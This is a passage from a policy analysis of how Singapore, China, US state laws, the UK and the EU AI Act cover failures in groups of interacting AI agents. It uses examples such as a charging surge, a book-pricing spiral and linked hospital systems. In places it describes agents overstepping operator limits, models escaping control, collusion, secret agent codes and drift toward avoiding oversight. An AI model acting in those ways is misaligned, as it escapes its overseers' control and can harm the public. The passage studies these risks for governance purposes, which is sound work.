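The agencies also define a "control incident", which occurs when "one or more SI agents takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or safeguards set by the operator. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies count actions prompted by a malicious input as instructed, so these can't be the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore covers much of what NIST's work on attacks leaves out. It applies to groups as well as single agents, whether or not anyone foresaw the behaviour. It also covers harm outside computer security, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions and the misuse of physical equipment as examples.

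But a control incident still requires an agent to overstep its operator's limits. Waymo's cars honked as programmed, and a pricing agent that raises profits by matching a rival's price may be doing what its owner wanted. Harm to neighbours or customers is therefore not a control incident if the agent stays within those limits. The grade is "named" for unauthorised coordination and "general" for other uninstructed behaviour. Agents that cause harm while following instructions are not covered. The agencies describe all ten practices as voluntary.

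### China's policy on agents

China's main text on agents mixes industrial policy with regulation. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies issued *Implementation Opinions* on the use and development of "intelligent agents". Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text in full and sums up its approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

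The text mostly treats interaction between agents as a capability to develop. The authorities want to improve collaboration among agents and study the technology it requires, including identity systems, payments and "conflict resolution", though they do not say which conflicts they mean. The safeguards mention systemic risk and loss of control in broad terms, but not collusion, miscoordination or emergent behaviour.

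Some of the plans would still help with group failures. The authorities intend to explore a registration platform that could record an agent's developer, how it is deployed and which protocols it uses. Such a register might have let the volunteers who traced agents' messages across the web identify the companies responsible. The authorities also want records that make agents' behaviour traceable in important settings. They encourage industry bodies to write their own rules on fair competition, which could cover collusion between agents, though the text leaves the content to industry.

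The authorities sort agents for supervision by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies mainly assess themselves, and platforms and industry bodies provide the remaining oversight. This makes sense for single agents but is less suited to groups. An assistant that books restaurant tables would presumably fall under the lighter supervision, even if thousands of such assistants were booking in the same city. A better scheme would also take into account how many agents are in use and what they share.

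The *Implementation Opinions* are graded "general" for systemic harm, and they name conflict only as a subject for research. Their binding force is less clear than that of Singapore's framework. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, calls them implementation guidelines. They set a direction for the authorities, who are to impose filing, testing and recalls under existing laws and standards, so a company's firm obligations come from those laws and standards.

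China may adopt more binding rules. PolicyCN notes that the State Council, the country's central government, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao sees July 2026 regulatory developments on ethics, agents and human-like AI as part of a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules.

### Binding laws in California and New York

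Apart from the EU's AI Act, the best-known binding laws on advanced AI are two American state laws, both focused on catastrophes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that develop "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The largest of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report certain incidents.

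SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model (1) gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or (3) escapes the control of its developer or user.

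A group of agents can meet this definition. If a swarm of them carried out a cyberattack that did enough damage, the developer of the model would have contributed to it, and the statute does not require the model to have acted alone. Several of its conditions nevertheless suit single systems better:

- Harm that builds up over thousands of separate transactions may not count as one incident.
- If agents running on many companies' models each add a little to the harm, each developer can argue that its own model's contribution was not material.
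- Price collusion is outside the definition however much it costs customers, because it is not on the list of conduct.
- The word "foreseeable" leaves room to argue about behaviour that surprised everyone.

The duties also fall on model developers, so they don't apply to a shop that runs a pricing agent. The grade is "general" for a few extreme outcomes and "none" for the rest.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to the Californian law. The legislature's original version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Like the Californian law, it covered only mass-casualty weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The act therefore gets the same grade as SB 53. It is binding, and its duties are due to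 begin in January 2027.

### The UK's reliance on existing law

The UK had no general AI statute in January 2026, when its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on agentic AI. The report gives the regulator's early thinking and creates no new duties. Its main legal point is that organisations remain responsible under data-protection law for the agents they develop or use. The UK's competition authority also applies its existing powers to agents.

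Data-protection law is binding and provides "general" coverage of some failures involving several AI systems. If one company's agent passes customers' details to another company's agent, the first company needs a lawful basis for sharing them, even if no employee planned the exchange. But the law covers only personal data, so the regulator has no power to act if the same two agents overload a shared computing service with requests that contain none.

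## Where do interacting agents fall under the EU AI Act?

A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on its AI system's category. An agent almost always counts as an AI system, but most agents do work that brings only light duties. A group of agents from different companies usually has no category, because nobody supplies the group or decides what it is for.

### 200,000 homes and one price signal

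Suppose three firms sell AI agents that manage home electricity use. Firm A serves 80,000 homes, firm B 70,000 and firm C 50,000. Each home has its own agent, which learns when the household needs its electric car and charges the car when power is cheap. The firms share no data. One windy evening the price drops at seven o'clock, and every agent starts charging at 5 kilowatts (kW). Demand jumps by 200,000 × 5 kW, or 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

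No agent has made a mistake. Grid operators want customers to move their demand to cheap hours, and a few thousand homes could do so without trouble. Whether a sudden gigawatt of demand causes a blackout depends on the grid's size and reserves, but this example assumes that it overloads some equipment and leaves a district without power. This is a coordination failure because all the households wanted a charged car and a working grid.

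The firms could fix this cheaply by having each agent wait for a random time of up to two hours. Demand would then rise by about 8 megawatts (MW) a minute instead of 1,000 MW at once. But if only firm A introduced the delay, the other firms' agents would still add 600 MW at seven o'clock, and firm A's customers might miss part of the cheap period. Because no firm gains much by introducing the delay alone, it matters whether the Act requires any of them to do so.

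### What counts as one AI system

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) part by part and concludes that an AI agent meets all of it. Agents work with varying amounts of human approval, their memory lets them adapt, and their tools let them change things outside the conversation. The energy agents qualify because they work out for themselves when to charge.

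The Act's definition of an AI system requires it to infer from its input. A plain timer that switches on below a price chosen by the customer doesn't do this, so it probably falls outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. Yet 200,000 such timers would cause the same surge, because the harm depends on how many devices switch on together rather than on how their software works.

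The law firm Bristows thinks it is harder to decide how many AI systems a deployment contains when it uses agents. One agent may delegate work to several others, and together they can count as one system or several, depending on whether the helpers are placed on the market independently or serve only as internal parts. Firm A's 80,000 agents are copies of one product, so the three firms supply three systems in total.

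The group as a whole does not fit the Act's definition of an AI system, even though together the agents turn a price into a gigawatt of demand. The definition covers a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and nobody designed the group. Calling the group a fourth system would also achieve little, because nobody supplies or uses the three fleets as a whole. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or into service there, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also places duties on other parties, such as deployers, but each of them handles a particular system.

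### High-risk status through product law

High-risk status would matter for the surge because providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and monitor their systems in use. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this monitoring explicitly includes interactions. Nugteren is a policy fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and also works at Microsoft AI.

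Article 6 has two routes to high-risk status. Under one of them, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that the EU's product-safety laws require a third party to assess, or a safety component of such a product.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed what counts as a safety component. Under the new definition in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if it is something "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" them. According to the preamble, systems meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance have no safety function.

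The energy agents exist to save money, so their purpose doesn't make them high-risk. They might still qualify if their failure could be dangerous, for example if a faulty agent could overheat a charger. But no agent fails on the evening of the surge, so the provision doesn't cover the surge. If firm A's agents were high-risk because of charger fires, firm A would have to assess them more thoroughly and might happen to notice the risk to the grid, even though the rule is about single homes.

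A connected charger also contains a radio, which brings it under another product law. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union changed the rules in the Omnibus, so the AI inside a product is no longer high-risk just because the product needs a third-party assessment for something like radio interference.

### High-risk status through purpose

The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The list is exhaustive, so an agent whose purpose is not on it is not high-risk by this route, whatever harm it might do. Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent as high-risk, but not an ordinary sales or coding agent. The list covers pricing only for life and health insurance, so the filling stations' pricing software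 is not high-risk, even where it raises margins.

For the energy agents, the relevant area is critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* sums up the draft guidelines as three conditions that a system must meet together:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the management and operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
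- The organisation deploying it is one that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on resilience.

The energy firms are in a covered sector, but their agents would fail the condition on safety. The European Commission counts demand response (shifting consumption to suit the grid) and aggregation (pooling many customers) as parts of electricity supply. A member state might also designate firm A as critical, since its agents can switch 400 MW. However, the draft requires a system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and it excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency.

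The draft's own examples show how narrow this is:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Warns the control centre of impending outages | No | One precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
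| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Directly protects road users |

The imbalance forecasts are the example most similar to the surge. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies in the electricity market, and that their reactions could affect grid stability and cause the supply to malfunction. It still doesn't classify the forecasting system as high-risk, because the harm is indirect. By that reasoning, the energy agents are unlikely to qualify as high-risk, since each contributes only 5 kW and the harm depends on 199,999 others. The grid operator's software for detecting the instability these agents cause could still be high-risk.

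The draft also tells readers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This makes sense for one system, but several providers may rely on the same backup. For example, grid operators can automatically disconnect some customers to save the rest of the network, and each firm could reasonably cite this protection. The protection might cope with a mistake by any one firm but not with all three fleets at once.

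If the households had used general-purpose assistants instead of specialised energy agents, the classification would depend partly on how the provider presented them. The European Commission considers high-risk uses part of an assistant's intended purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The assistant is then high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests that the assistant is suitable for them.

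This passage may bring more agents into the high-risk category than any other in the draft. But an assistant would qualify because somebody might use it for a task such as screening job applicants, not because thousands of copies might charge cars at the same time. Its provider could also avoid the category by stating clear limits in all its materials.

### Linked agents as a single system

In one passage of the draft, the European Commission treats "the combined configuration" of several AI systems as a single system when they belong to a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision.

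Suppose an employer uses one agent to extract facts from CVs, another to score the applicants and a third to write the shortlist. Article 6(3) can exempt preparatory work from the high-risk category, and the provider might claim this exemption for the first agent. Under the draft, the exemption does not apply if the agents together influence key aspects of the hiring decision, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a system into parts. The draft extends this principle to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

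The energy agents don't meet that condition. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as described in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The documents from firms A, B and C all describe cheaper charging, and none gives a purpose for all 200,000 agents together. The agents also don't coordinate through linked actions, since they have only a price in common. Nugteren welcomes the principle as a barrier to circumvention but finds that it doesn't cover the collective risks of agents under separate control.

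Common ownership alone would not change the result. If firm A bought its two rivals and ran all the agents, their purpose would still be to save money, so they would still not be high-risk under the draft. The merged firm could add the random delay everywhere, which three separate firms have little reason to do, but the Act would not require it.

The agents together could count as one high-risk system if they shared a protective function. Suppose a grid operator hired all three firms to cut demand in emergencies, so that overloaded lines would not be damaged. The combination could qualify if the operator was a designated critical entity and deployed the service. It would be less clear which firm was the provider of the whole system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which might settle this.

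The classification guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. The consultation on them closed on 23 July, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed them as a draft a week later. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. That version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national regulators are likely to start from it, and a provider that disagrees with it will need good arguments.

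### The light duties on everything else

The AI Act attaches few duties to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. The European Commission states on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. That may be true of each system separately, but the energy agents, which individually fit this description, pose a greater risk when they all respond to the same price.

The firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. Article 50 also requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Nugteren reports that the Commission's May 2026 draft on transparency applied this to agents and treated an exchange of actions as an interaction, even without conversation. If a provider can't reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever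 such contact is likely.

These duties would have made no difference to the surge, because a customer who knows that an AI agent charges the car still doesn't know what the neighbours' agents will do at seven o'clock. The Act also doesn't require the firms to tell one another, or the grid operator, how many homes they serve or how their agents respond to prices, so its coverage of the surge at the level of systems is "none".

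Nugteren identifies the same gap more generally. When agents with only light duties affect one another, or influence a later high-risk decision, they may create collective risks that no provider has to assess. Nugteren doesn't think the Act should cover all such risks, and suggests competition law may be better suited to cartel-like collusion, and sectoral rules to some risks in energy, health or finance. The surge is a good candidate for electricity regulation, because a grid operator can measure total demand and has good reason to limit sudden jumps, whether agents or timers cause them.

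### Duties on the underlying model

The developer of a general-purpose model has its own duties under the Act. If firms A and B both built their agents on the same large language model, its developer would be the only company with a product in 150,000 of the homes. Since copies of one model often act alike, the developer might be able to prevent much of the surge by changing how the model reacts to prices.

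The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it. That compute threshold is a tenth of California's threshold for frontier models. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and tampering and report serious incidents.

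The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

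A blackout could meet most of this definition. It would harm public safety, and the model's wide use would have helped to cause it. The link to advanced capabilities is weaker, because a simple timer could also start charging at seven o'clock. A developer could therefore argue that the surge is not a systemic risk under the Act. The Act's model duties are better suited to sophisticated collusion than to simple crowding of this kind. If agents planned a joint attack or developed a secret code, the developer's argument would be weaker, because those failures do depend on advanced capabilities.

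Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show how they meet these duties. Nugteren summarises it as listing "collusion and miscoordination as model propensities requiring evaluation". A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, not just the ability to do so. Nugteren adds that the Code calls for safety measures, including "techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents". The Code also treats tool use, interaction with other AI systems and access to critical infrastructure as relevant capabilities.

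Collusion and miscoordination are therefore "named", but in a voluntary document. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to official technical standards. But only official standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The energy firms have no duties under the Code unless they develop such a model themselves. If firm C runs its agents on a model below the threshold, that model's developer doesn't have the systemic-risk duties either.

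### Why tests of one model can miss the problem

Suppose a tester gives the model a car, a price forecast and a deadline, and the model correctly starts charging at seven o'clock. With two copies, the demand is 10 kW, which is still harmless. A tester would find the surge only by simulating many homes together with the limits of the grid. The model has no bad tendency to detect, because starting at seven is sensible for one home, even though it is dangerous when 200,000 homes do it.

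Nugteren argues that a test of one model's tendencies cannot detect effects that exist only between models. This is right if the tester examines the model alone, but a developer can also test several copies together. Huang and colleagues found price collusion with only three sellers, and many of the failures Anthropic found appeared among copies of a single model. Such tests are better at detecting failures that occur in small groups than failures that depend on large numbers of agents.

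It is much harder for a developer to test its model with other companies' models. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each combination may behave differently when its instructions or tools change. The developer may also lack access to its competitors' newest agents. Nugteren accepts that providers can't test against every partner.

Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) as evidence that a pair of models can behave differently from either model alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model separately. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to interaction, which is too strong, because the paper was about people who combine models to misuse them. The experiment shows that separate tests can underestimate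 what two models can do together, but provides little evidence that they would do it without an attacker.

Nugteren proposes testing typical situations instead of every combination. Developers would examine how a model behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that have different objectives. They would also state where they had done no multi-agent testing, and the companies that build and run agents would test them in their actual surroundings. This plan is realistic, but the surge would fit none of the three situations, because the energy agents were not competing, had clear instructions and shared the same objective. The list would need a fourth situation in which many agents receive the same signal.

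Supervision has a similar problem. Under the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most AI systems that a model's developer, or another company in its group, builds on that model. The three energy firms use somebody else's model, so national authorities would supervise their agents. If the firms were in three different countries, three national authorities and the AI Office could each be responsible for part of the surge, with no authority responsible for all of it.

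### Does the Act need a category for agents?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's existing categories are good enough for agents. The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because a definition based on what systems do doesn't need updating each time developers find a new way to build them. They think the Act already deals with the risks of agents in principle, but that companies lack detailed guidance on how to comply. In April 2026, they noted that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's drafts from the following month filled part of that gap.

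They advise providers to start with a complete list of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For a recruitment agent, such a list would cover most of what matters. Firm A's list would include the charger, the price feed and the household. It would probably not include the agents of firms B and C, which are connected to firm A's agents only through the price and the power lines. The argument that the Act covers agents is convincing for each agent as a system, but it does not show that the Act covers the group.

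Other authors want new categories, and Nugteren describes two proposals from 2025. In *Ahead of the Curve*, written for the think tank The Future Society, Oueslati and Staes-Polet argue that autonomous action, tool use and coordination among agents may justify updating Annex III. Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo go further in *Agentic AI*, proposing a "risk jump" that would automatically make any system above a certain level of autonomy high-risk, whatever its purpose.

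Under the Annex III list, a provider describes the purpose of a general agent before anyone knows what customers will do with it. A risk jump would solve this problem, but it could also bring the full high-risk duties to large numbers of coding and office assistants. Nugteren would therefore treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The classification would also consider whether an agent can start tasks without a prompt, long after its original instructions, and how sensitive its tools are. For example, it would distinguish an agent that can only use a search engine from one with access to bank accounts.

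These refinements are sensible for single agents, but they could exclude the energy agents. Each one can operate a single car charger, which is hardly a sensitive tool. The danger comes from many agents responding in similar ways, which does not depend on how autonomous each one is. A threshold based on the total demand that a provider's agents can switch at once would fit the example better. Firm A's 400 MW would exceed a limit of, say, 50 MW.

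Such a threshold could work even if every firm remained responsible only for its own agents. No firm gained by being the only one to add the random delay, but if the duties of high-risk providers led all three to add it, the surge would disappear without any rule about the group. The threshold would be less useful against failures that arise from a particular combination of agents, because each provider might follow its duties carefully and still not know what to change.

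The European Commission could make some of these changes itself. It says it must review the Annex III list every year and can add new uses under Article 7. The new uses must fall within the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. Control of household electricity demand could qualify, since electricity supply is already in one of those areas. The Commission probably could not add a risk jump that applied in every area, so the Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act. They recently moved in the opposite direction by narrowing the definition of a safety component, citing the burden on companies.

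### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left the rules on general-purpose models in place. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties through product law | 2 August 2028 |

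In December 2026, the developer of the model in firm A's agents therefore already has duties under the Act, but the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to anyone. The European Parliament and Council postponed them partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the European Parliament reported that the rest were still in development. Nannini and colleagues expect the risk management standard to require providers to consider an agent's autonomy and adaptiveness. They also quote The Future Society's prediction that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

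Some high-risk agents will be exempt from the duties even after these dates. McCann FitzGerald explains that an Annex III system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, though a system used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus applies this exemption to the type of system, not to each copy. Suppose firm A's agents did have a protective function that made them high-risk. If firm A lawfully installed the first one in November 2027, it could later install the same design in another 79,999 homes without meeting the high-risk requirements for any of them.

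## Why is behaviour that nobody foresaw hard to classify?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has no duty to plan for a risk that it could not reasonably have foreseen. But if a high-risk system changes in a way that its provider did not foresee, the system may need a whole new assessment.

A hospital example in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, is useful for testing both rules. Different vendors supply the hospital with four high-risk AI systems:

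- **System A** estimates how risky surgery is for each patient.
- **System B** takes that rating into account when it suggests doses of anaesthetic.
- **System C** monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those with a high rating from System A.
- **System D** helps staff allocate beds, partly on the basis of System C's output.

Each system has passed its own assessment and performs acceptably alone.

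### What a provider has to foresee

Under the risk management duty set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use a system for its intended purpose. The 2021 proposal for the Act covered all foreseeable risks, but lawmakers later added "reasonably" without defining it.

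A provider may fail to foresee that its system will interact with others, that a type of failure may follow, or that a particular event will happen, and in 2026 these oversights are not equally excusable.

Companies can now hardly claim that interaction between AI systems is unforeseeable. System A's vendor sells ratings that other software can read, and companies have built protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, so that agents from different providers can work together. Nugteren argues that the claim becomes harder to defend as such deployments become standard practice. It is more believable where nobody designed the systems to interact, as with the cars in Waymo's parking lot.

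Many types of failure are foreseeable too, because researchers have documented them. Besides herding and tacit collusion, Darius and colleagues describe chaotic markets and agents that develop their own ways of communicating.

A particular event can still be unforeseeable. System C's vendor may know that ratings from other software can shift, but not that an update to System A will change them for elderly patients next March. This should rarely matter under Article 9, because the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a provider can estimate both without predicting the specific event.

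It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the type of failure. "AI systems may interact badly" is foreseeable for every product but too vague to help an engineer. If the description were as detailed as the accident itself, almost nobody could have foreseen it, so almost everyone would be excused. A sensible description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, if the description is "the ratings that System C receives may shift after an update", the vendor can make System C check for such shifts.

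Article 9 is also limited to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. System A's vendor can't redesign System C, but it can warn the hospital that an update will change the ratings. A provider's duty can therefore include some risks even if the harm would arise in somebody else's product.

### Two sensible rules and a $23.7 million book

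Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, as a 2011 case involving two Amazon booksellers shows. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen recounts how a member of Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy an out-of-print book on fly development and found two new copies for sale, each for more than $1.7 million. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

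Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. If the other seller's price had been fixed, either rule would have produced a single reasonable price.

Together, the rules multiplied the price in each round by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. If bordeebook's price started at $100, it would have been 100 × 1.268ⁿ dollars after n rounds. The number of rounds needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is therefore:

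n = ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 52

At one round a day, that is about seven and a half weeks. The starting price is an assumption, but the prices Eisen recorded fit the formula. Starting from $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching, the formula reaches the peak price in almost exactly eight rounds.

Prices keep rising whenever the product of the two ratios is greater than 1. With profnath's discount, any markup above about 0.17% would have made them rise, while a markup of 0.1% would have made them fall slowly. Whether bordeebook's rule was safe therefore depended on a number in profnath's program. Bordeebook could have worked out that number from public prices, as Eisen did, but not by testing only its own program.

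Somebody eventually noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed, to $134.97. These simple pricing rules would not be high-risk under the Act and might not count as AI, but their arithmetic is easy to follow.

Neither program had a price limit. A limit of $200 would have stopped the spiral in the third round. To choose that limit, a seller only had to foresee that its program might produce an absurd price, not how. Foreseeing the type of failure is enough when a simple precaution works against many causes. Such a precaution is harder to find for System C, because a low risk rating is normal for any one patient, even if an update has made low ratings too common for System C's settings.

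### Too many combinations to test

The booksellers could have found their problem by testing one pair of programs. With n different agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible groups of three, so a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If each test took an hour and the tests ran back to back, testing every pair would take almost seven months, and testing every group of three would take more than 18 years. Changing one agent would mean retesting 99 pairs and 4,851 groups of three.

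There are too many combinations to test them all, but testing some is still useful. Many of the hundred agents may never interact, and others may be copies of the same model, which would leave fewer combinations to test. A few well-chosen partners can also represent many others. For example, bordeebook would have discovered the spiral if it had tested its rule against any program that undercut it by a few per cent.

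Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, so a provider still has to know what to look for. This suits failures that somebody has already imagined. A broad metric, such as the ratio of price to cost, can also detect failures with unexpected causes, but only if they affect what it measures.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

The Act's second rule on foresight applies after a high-risk system is in use. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, the modified system should count as a new AI system and be assessed again. If a customer or another third party makes the change, that party becomes the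 new system's provider.

As an exception, changes in the performance of a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment leaves more room for later changes, but the provider has to examine all of them beforehand.

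Changes in a model's behaviour may be impossible to examine properly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating how far a given amount of extra training might change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. A provider could instead measure the behaviour regularly and undo the learning if the behaviour left the assessed range. The measurements would have to be detailed, because an average can hide changes. Two versions of a model might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but get different questions wrong, so as many as 40 results could differ.

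CERRE's hospital example shows that the rule can also miss a change in the group. System A's vendor releases a routine update, which it had declared in advance and which makes ratings more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the update cuts the share of these patients rated high-risk from 40% to 25%. The 15% no longer rated high-risk now have to deteriorate further before System C raises the alarm, even though its vendor chose the alarm settings for the old ratings. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has modified System C, but the hospital's systems as a group may have become more dangerous.

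In some cases, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would treat linked systems as a single system. That might make the update a modification of the whole system, but it would still be unclear who had to have it assessed, the hospital or one of the vendors.

### Change without an update

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone releasing an update. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

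- **Anticipated adaptation:** The agent chooses among documented tools, looks up information or adapts within a conversation. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Learning after deployment:** The agent's underlying model changes as it learns from use. This may be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it.
- **Emergent drift:** The agent finds new ways to use its tools, goes beyond its documented uses, accumulates memories that alter its behaviour, or develops ways to avoid oversight. This is the hardest case.

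The boundary between anticipated adaptation and emergent drift is unclear, because a provider may foresee a feature but not its effects. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which applicants managers hire. Many applicants then start using their own agents, which answer messages within seconds. From its notes, the recruitment agent begins to associate fast replies with successful hires, so it ranks slower applicants lower. The provider planned for the notes, but not for a ranking that puts people without agents at a disadvantage.

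It is uncertain whether this counts as "a change to an AI system". The recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, which somebody has to install. Nannini and colleagues trace the concept to EU product-safety law, where the official test for software updates assumes a distinct event after which somebody supplies the changed product. The recruitment agent instead changed gradually while in use. No single party clearly modified it either, because the managers, the applicants and the applicants' agents all contributed.

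Gradual change is also easy to overlook. If a slower applicant's chance of being shortlisted fell by 1% each week, no weekly report would look alarming, but after a year it would have fallen by about 41%. CERRE suggests the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. The same check would help detect drift if it compared the agent with the original assessment rather than with the previous week. CERRE would otherwise keep routine changes outside the rule, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. That approach would benefit CERRE's members, some of which, including Apple and Microsoft, gave the project support or input.

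### Does untraceable drift make an agent illegal?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. If a provider can't detect drift, they argue, it can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, so it fails to meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

The word "currently" is wrong. When they wrote in April 2026, the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Their reasoning is convincing once the duties apply, because a provider must then be able to evaluate whether its system still complies.

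Nannini and colleagues' conclusion concerns only drift that a provider cannot trace. They cite a study by Rath that measured several kinds of drift in groups of language-model agents. They recommend saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, so that the provider can replay what happened and tell real drift from random variation. The Act doesn't prescribe this method. A provider might instead show that error rates, the treatment of different groups and the number of forbidden actions had stayed within the assessed limits, even if it could not explain every change in behaviour. Such evidence may be hard to produce for groups of agents since, according to Nannini and colleagues, nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift in them.

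Even perfect tracking of each agent would miss some failures, because a group's behaviour can change while every agent keeps following the same rules. Bordeebook applied the same markup when its price was $100 as when it was $23 million. In the hospital, System C still responds to each rating as its vendor intended.

### What a provider can see in its own logs

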